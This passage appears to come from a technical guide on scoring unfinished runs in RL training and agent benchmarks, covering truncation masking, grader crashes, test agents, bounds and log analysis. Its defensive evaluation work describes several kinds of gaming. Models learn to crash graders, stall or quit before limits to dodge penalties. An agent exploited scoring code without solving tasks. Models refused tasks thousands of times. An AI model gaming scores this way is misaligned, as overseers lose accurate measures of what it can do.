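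| Test | Masked, 32,000 tokens | Unmasked, 32,000 tokens | Masked, 64,000 tokens | Unmasked, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

At 64,000 tokens, the unmasked model stayed ahead on all four tests. This matters because DeepCoder's developers had concluded from their earlier programming model that masking helps a model use longer limits after training.

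The differences in mathematics are small, though. The Nvidia team estimates that random variation in the responses gives an AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference between two such scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a 1.2-point lead could easily be luck. The three-point lead on LiveCodeBench v6 is more convincing, but it too compares one trained model with another. These results are a good reason to doubt DeepCoder's conclusion, but they don't establish the opposite.

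The length limit can't fully explain the disagreement about masking, because the Skywork and Nvidia teams disagree when both use a limit of 8,000 tokens. Both trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, had broadly similar shares of cut-off responses, and tested the trained models at 32,000 tokens. Their different starting models might matter, as might whether masking came before or after the group mean, which the Nvidia report doesn't specify.

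#### Masking only some responses

A programming study suggests that the amount of masking also matters. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), masking every cut-off response made performance rise quickly and then fall sharply. The researchers got more stable training and a higher final score by masking a response only if it met four conditions:

- It had reached the length limit.
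- It was correct or incomplete, rather than wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before them, a simple test for repetition.
- A random draw selected it.

The first three conditions protect long but reasonable work from punishment. The random draw ensures that exceeding the limit still carries a penalty on average. If the draw exempts 30% of the eligible responses, the other 70% still receive the usual penalty.

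More masking made responses grow faster and settle closer to the length limit, as the theory predicts. Masking 30% of cut-off responses lengthened responses about as quickly as masking all of them, so partial masking reduces the problem less than one might expect. It also slowed the early gains, although performance eventually peaked higher.

#### Masking most of the batch

Masking can also leave a model with too little to learn from. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Verma describes a training run that stalled after he turned on a commonly recommended masking setting. Many of the model's responses were long for good reasons and reached the length limit, so the setting discarded "most of the batch".

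Suppose six of eight responses reach the length limit, and each of the other two has a 50% chance of being right. If training masks the cut-off responses before computing the group mean, the model learns only when one finished answer is right and the other is wrong, which happens in half of such groups. If cut-off responses score zero instead, the model learns whenever at least one finished answer is right, which happens in three quarters of them.

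Verma solved the problem by raising the length limit so that the responses could finish. He recommends masking only when cut-offs are unusual, and always tracking how much of the batch a setting removes. His account covers one run and gives no exact share, but the mechanism is simple and a developer can check for it in a few minutes.

#### What seems to decide

Together, the studies suggest that masking helps most when the limit interrupts good reasoning, enough responses finish to learn from, and the cut-off responses still count in the group mean or the critic's data. It helps least when most cut-off responses are repetitive, or when users will also run the model under a tight limit, because a model that has learned to be brief then has an advantage.

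At short limits, more of the zeros given to cut-off responses are unfair, which favors masking, but masking also removes more of the batch and weakens the incentive to finish. A developer with enough compute can raise the limit instead of choosing between zeros and masking. Otherwise, the developer should compare the two treatments by the share of all responses that are right, and also record the share that finish.

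### Agents that run out of steps

Agents that use tools can run out of actions as well as tokens. In *IMAgent* (2025), Dong, Yue and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions about one or more images. The agent can zoom in on part of an image or ask to see an image again, up to five times per question. The training code masks the whole run if the agent exceeds this limit, writes a response that is too long or gives no final answer.

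The researchers didn't want to discourage the agent from using its tools. Comparing images often takes several steps, and scoring every over-long run as a failure might teach the agent to answer after a single look. Removing the mask lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 49.2 to 46.2 on the team's own multi-image test, and from 88.5 to 84.3 on V*, a test of small details in single images. On most of the other tests the difference was about a point or less, and on one the agent trained without the mask scored slightly higher.

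This kind of masking carries the same risk as masking long responses. A wrong answer gets a negative advantage, while a run that never answers gets none. As training makes wrong answers less likely, other outcomes become more likely, including running out of steps.

The trained agent doesn't seem to have learned to stall. In four of the tests, it averaged 1.0 to 1.7 tool calls per question, far below the limit of five. An agent trained for longer, or on tasks it usually fails, might behave differently.

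The three reasons for masking also deserve different treatment. An agent that reaches the limit while still examining new parts of an image may be doing useful work. Stopping without an answer is entirely the agent's choice, so it would be safer to score it as a wrong answer. Another option would be to treat the limit as a truncation and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing, but GRPO has no critic to supply that estimate.

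### When the grader fails during training

A response can also finish but receive no valid reward because the grader crashes. Masters and colleagues compared how two training libraries handle such crashes and found that verifiers records a zero, while TRL marks the reward as missing.

A false zero affects every response in the group because it changes the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the first two of four responses are right, and the grader crashes on the first:

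| | Response 1 (right) | Response 2 (right) | Response 3 (wrong) | Response 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grading | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Response 1 receives a false zero | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Response 1 left out | No update | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The false zero turns the reward for response 1 into a punishment. It also increases the reinforcement of response 2 by 73% and reduces the punishment of the two wrong answers by 42%. Leaving out response 1 also changes how strongly the other three are reinforced or punished, but by less, and it doesn't punish a right answer.

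The effect can be worse on easy problems. If all four responses are right, the group should not change the model. But if one is wrongly scored zero, it gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so the largest update in the group pushes the model away from a right answer.

Even a low error rate can affect many groups. If a grader fails on 2% of responses at random, about 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one failure. A zero does no harm when the answer was wrong, but identifying those cases requires a working grader.

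TRL's marker distinguishes a missing grade from a wrong answer, but whether this helps depends on how later code handles it. If the code leaves out the marked response, the result is the one in the last row of the table. If it counts the missing grade as zero when adding up the rewards, the response again gets a false zero.

As in evaluation, leaving a response out is safe only if it didn't cause the grader to crash. Otherwise the response doesn't get the negative advantage that other wrong answers receive, and a programming model could learn to hang the grader on problems it can't solve. If the grader fails again on the saved response but works on others, the response is probably the cause and should score zero.

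## Testing the scoring rule and reporting unfinished runs

Evaluators can catch many of these problems before they publish a score or train a model on it. They should first write down the score for each way a run can end, then check the rule with simple test agents, calculate how much the unfinished runs could change the result, and publish how many runs ended each way.

### Fixing the rule before the first run

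For each way a run can end, the evaluator should write down the score, whether the run stays in the denominator, what evidence identifies the ending, and whether a rerun is allowed. The rule also has to cover runs that fit two of these endings, such as one where the agent saves a wrong answer and then runs out of time.

Evaluators should decide how to score unfinished runs before they see any results. Otherwise, they can choose separately whether to drop timeouts, refusals and outages or count them as failures. Those three choices allow eight different headline scores, and the evaluator can publish the highest.

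Official guidance on this is recent. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published a guide that builds on the draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their plans and a draft of the results report before they start work on the model. If that draft report had an empty cell for each way a run can end, evaluators would have to decide how to score each one. The guide leaves tests of agents largely to other documents, and it doesn't prescribe a score for each kind of failure.

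The guide also recommends starting with small trial runs and labelling every log as debugging, development or final. Evaluators should attach the label before the run starts, because otherwise someone could relabel a disappointing final run as debugging. They should also choose the scoring rule before any trial with a real competitor, since even a small trial can show which rule would favour that competitor.

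Preregistration can't stop a developer from running the whole benchmark in private and then registering the most favourable scoring rule. Benchmark organisers can prevent this by running the final test themselves on tasks the developer hasn't seen.

### Sending in test agents

A null agent is a program that does nothing. It takes almost no compute to run and shows the score an agent gets for inaction. A few other simple programs test the other ways a run can end. The table is for a scoring rule that gives unfinished runs zero.

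| Test agent | Expected score | What a surprising score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sends only empty replies | Zero, except where inaction is correct | The grader accepts an empty answer or an unchanged environment |
| Quits at once | Zero, with the same exception | The code treats a normal exit as a pass |
| Crashes on its first action | Zero, with one crash recorded per task | Crashed runs get a default value or disappear |
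| Stalls until the limit | Zero, with one timeout recorded per task | Timeouts get a default value or disappear |
| Guesses | The rate expected by chance | The answers are predictable, or the agent gets too many attempts |
| Submits the reference solution | 100% | The grader rejects correct work, or the limit is too short |

The guessing agent needs the same number of attempts as real agents. On questions with four options, it should get about 25% right with one attempt, but about 76% if it guesses at random five times and needs only one success.

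An agent that crashes on every task is a poor test of the final average, because code that drops crashes has nothing left to average. A better test agent submits the reference solution on 50 of 100 tasks, submits a wrong answer on 25 and crashes on the other 25. Its score then reveals how the code treats a crash:

| Score | Treatment of crashes |
|---|---|
| 50% | Counted as failures |
| 62.5% | Given half credit |
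| 66.7% | Dropped |
| 75% | Counted as successes |

The same test works for timeouts, refusals and unreadable verdicts. The evaluator should run it through the entire process, up to the number that will be published, because the code that calculates the average may drop runs that the grader handled correctly. Different kinds of crash also need separate tests, because the results file may include a run that stops with an error message but omit one that the system kills for using too much memory.

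Zhu and colleagues include null agents in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of recommendations for benchmark designers. Several other items cover the same ground as the test agents:

- Provide an automatic solver to show that the tasks work.
- Investigate odd results in early trials, such as agents that solve only the hard tasks.
- Make sure that an agent can't pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer.
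- Detect interruptions in outside services, and stop the evaluation when they occur.
- Report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

The team assessed ten popular benchmarks and credited only GAIA, a test of general assistants, with reporting a trivial agent's results. That agent was a search engine, a more capable baseline than an agent that does nothing.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and works out its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This fault had inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so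 consistently that the team became suspicious and found that the agents could contact the server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

In both cases, the grader accepted a sign of an attack as proof that the attack had worked, much as other graders accept an unchanged database as proof that an agent refused a request. Neither fault involved an unfinished run, but a test agent that sent one query containing SLEEP and then quit would have exposed the first one.

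A good result on the checklist doesn't show that a benchmark is secure, and test agents find only the weaknesses someone thought to test for. Zhu and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the code of GAIA or of OSWorld, a test of computer use, but the Berkeley agent built to exploit scoring systems later got high scores on both without solving a task.

### When doing nothing is right

A null agent's score can be correct. On τ-bench, the null agent passed when a customer asked to change a non-refundable ticket, because leaving the booking alone was the right outcome. A pass should require evidence that the agent looked at the booking before declining the change.

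Requiring a particular lookup command is a weak test, because an agent can run the command and ignore the result. A better test requires the agent to state a fact it could learn only by looking, such as the ticket type, and to say clearly that the change isn't possible.

The grader must also reject answers that include the right fact by accident. Zhu and colleagues tested a "spamming" agent that replied with the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, compared with 38% and 6% for the silent agent. The extra passes came from tasks where the grader only searched the reply for text from the database. Asking for the ticket type in a separate field that accepts only one answer would prevent this.

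### Worst-case bounds

Even a well-tested rule leaves some runs without a result. The evaluator can show how much they matter by calculating the score twice, once as if they had all failed and once as if they had all succeeded:

lowest score = correct / all runs

highest score = (correct + unfinished) / all runs

Agent A, with 60 correct and 20 unfinished runs out of 100, would score between 60% and 80%. Agent B, with 54 correct and 40 unfinished, would score between 54% and 94%. These ranges cover every rule that gives an unfinished run between 0 and 1 point. They also cover dropping unfinished runs, which is the same as giving each one the average score of the finished runs.

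The ranges overlap, so the ranking depends on how unfinished runs are scored. A could be ahead by as much as 26 points (80 − 54) or behind by as much as 34 (94 − 60). An evaluator who reports only that A won by six points is giving the result of one scoring rule, and another rule could put A behind.

When two systems' ranges don't overlap, their ranking is the same however the unfinished runs are scored. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, SWE-agent scores between about 23% and 33%, depending on how its missing patches are counted, while Agentless scores about 39% even if all its missing patches count as failures.

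The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach to missing data in the late 1980s. He distinguished between uncertainty from having too few observations and uncertainty from not seeing some outcomes. Running 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would reduce the first kind. But if 40% of B's runs still had no result, its range would still be 40 points wide.

The main objection is that the bounds are often too wide to use. Knowing that B would solve between 54% and 94% of tasks does little to help a buyer choose between A and B. The upper bound can also be absurd, since it assumes that even an agent stuck in a loop for an hour would have succeeded. The bounds still show how much of a published ranking depends on assumptions.

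### Narrowing the bounds

Manski advises adding assumptions one at a time and showing what each contributes, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

Harder tasks usually take longer, so it is reasonable to assume that unfinished runs would have succeeded no more often than finished ones. The highest possible score is then the success rate among finished runs. B got 90% of its finished runs right, so at most 36 of its 40 unfinished runs would have succeeded, and its highest possible score falls from 94% to 90%. A's falls from 80% to 75%.

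Knowing why runs didn't finish can narrow the range much further. When we measure how many tasks each agent solves within the limits, a run has failed if it reached a limit or if the agent declined or crashed. If 17 of A's unfinished runs and 25 of B's ended in these ways, only 3 of A's results and 15 of B's are still unknown.

| Assumption | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–80% | 54–94% |
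| Unfinished runs succeed no more often than finished ones | 60–75% | 54–90% |
| Limits, refusals and agent crashes count as failures | 60–63% | 54–69% |

A sensitivity analysis then asks what would have to be true for the ranking to change. Let *q* be the share of the unknown runs that would have succeeded, and suppose it is the same for both agents. B is ahead when

54 + 15*q* > 60 + 3*q*

which means that *q* is above 50%. Statisticians call this a tipping point. Among the runs with known results, A succeeded in 60 of 97 and B in 54 of 85, or 62% and 64%. If outages and grader faults struck at random, *q* would probably be near those values and B would be slightly ahead. If they mostly struck long runs on hard tasks, *q* could easily be below 50%, which would put A ahead.

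The evaluator can then look for evidence about *q* instead of arguing about the rule. The best evidence comes from rerunning the tasks that an outage interrupted and regrading the saved work from runs where the grader failed. If checking every run is impractical, a random sample will give an estimate. The sample must be random because an evaluator who picks the runs that looked most promising will overestimate *q*.

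### What to publish

A short table gives readers the numbers they need to repeat these calculations. The one below uses the same two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Correct | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Cut off by time limit | 11 | 15 |
| Cut off by token limit | 4 | 4 |
| Declined or gave up | 1 | 4 |
| Agent crashed | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure errors | 2 | 10 |
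| Grader errors | 1 | 5 |
| Reruns (not part of the total) | 4 | 12 |

The rows from "correct" to "grader errors" must add up to the number of runs assigned. The evaluator should set that number before the first run, because a count taken from the results file would miss any run that was never recorded there. The table should also include the limits, the scoring rule and the total cost of all attempts.

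Few benchmark papers provide such counts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked whether papers name each type of failure, count it and link it to tasks. Of eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, only AgentBench's did this fully, three did it partly, and four did not do it at all. A single auditor scored the papers, using only an abstract and a code repository for two of the last four, so a second auditor might score some papers differently.

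AgentBench's paper has the best failure table of the eight, but its code leaves runs with a recorded error out of the accuracy calculation. Readers need to know how many runs failed, and also whether and how the headline score counts them.

Counts are accurate only if runs are labelled correctly, and an evaluator can still file a refusal under "infrastructure errors". Masters and colleagues therefore propose publishing the underlying records in a format they call a rollout card, which contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the timing and the final status of each run. Failures are logged as a change of status, so the record doesn't just stop when a run crashes. Each published score comes with the rule that produced it and a "drops manifest", which lists the data that the rule used, filtered out or merged.

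Others can use such records to calculate the score under a different rule without paying for new runs. Masters and colleagues did this with saved results from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% when they changed what counted as a pass. On τ-bench, switching graders reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A rollout card lets readers see what other scoring rules would give, though a developer can still choose the most favourable one. It offers less protection against a developer who deletes a bad batch of runs before making the card. A public list of assigned runs would reveal that some were missing. If privacy or licensing prevents full publication, the card should state what is missing and why.

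Testing software can make errors hard to overlook. Inspect AI, for example, reports them for each affected task. The evaluator still has to decide what to do with those tasks. One option is to set a maximum error rate in advance, such as 2%, and void the whole evaluation if it is exceeded. But this could let a developer try again without penalty after a bad start, so evaluators should publish the void attempts too.

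### Reading the logs

Counts don't show whether an agent was making progress when it reached the limit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators need to study logs of what an agent saw and did. Their examples include refusals that graders counted as failures to solve the task, and tests in which small gains in efficiency produced large gains in accuracy because timeouts were cutting runs off.

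The UK AI Security Institute reviewed logs from 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. About 30% of one model's logs were roughly 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually sent these through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

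A simple pass rate would have counted these attempts as failures, although the model had never tried the tasks. The institute concluded that it couldn't judge whether the model could solve them. Its researchers first noticed the refusals while reading a sample of failed attempts, and a plot of log lengths helped them estimate how common the problem was. Other models started a task and then stopped working on it, often with long messages explaining why it was impossible. A falling rate of tool calls was a useful sign of this.

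Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what to look for, checking that the logs are complete, testing the labels against human judgement, and then measuring how the labelled behaviour relates to success. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed guide with code examples.

The team tried its method on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. The two averages imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks this consistently. We would expect a rate this low if the tasks were broken, but also if the search had favoured difficult tasks. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, although they then checked each suspected fault by hand. The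 new average would be more convincing if they looked just as hard for faults that let agents pass.

The strongest objection to log analysis is that language models have to do most of the reading, and they make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a deliberate stall. A model that detects 90% of stalls but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary runs will flag 18 stalls and 49 ordinary runs, so almost three quarters of the flagged runs will be ordinary. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that people can check a sample of the labels. For something as rare as a deliberate stall, people should check every flagged run. Even then, a log may show that an agent stopped working but not why.

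### Signs that an agent is exploiting the rule

Evaluators should keep monitoring results after a benchmark or training run begins, because agents and developers adapt to the scoring rule. The clearest warning sign is that the score among finished runs rises while the completion rate falls. Suppose an agent used to finish 90% of its runs and get 60% of those right, and now finishes 70% and gets 72% of those right. Its score among finished runs has risen by 12 points, but the share of all tasks it solves has fallen from 54% to 50.4%. In the most extreme training run in the EasyPPO experiments, nearly all responses eventually ran out of space while the reward among finished ones rose.

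| Sign | Possible exploit | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs end just before the limit | The agent quits to avoid a timeout penalty | Change the limit and see whether the endings move with it |
| One agent has far more infrastructure errors than others on the same machines | The agent causes the errors | Run its tasks again on fresh machines |
| Grader errors increase during training | The model has learned to produce output that breaks the grader | Regrade the saved output with a repaired grader |
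| Harmful acts and useful work fall together | The agent does less of everything | Compare harm and completed tasks in the same runs |
| A test agent scores more than it did at launch | A change to the scoring code has opened a loophole | Compare the two versions of the code |

Each sign can also have an innocent cause. A slower server, for example, would lower the completion rate even if the agent hadn't changed. To tell the difference, the evaluator can compare tasks the agent used to solve with tasks it used to get wrong. If unfinished runs have increased from 10% to 30% in both groups, the server is a likely explanation. If they have increased only on tasks the agent used to get wrong, the agent is probably abandoning runs that would have lowered its score.
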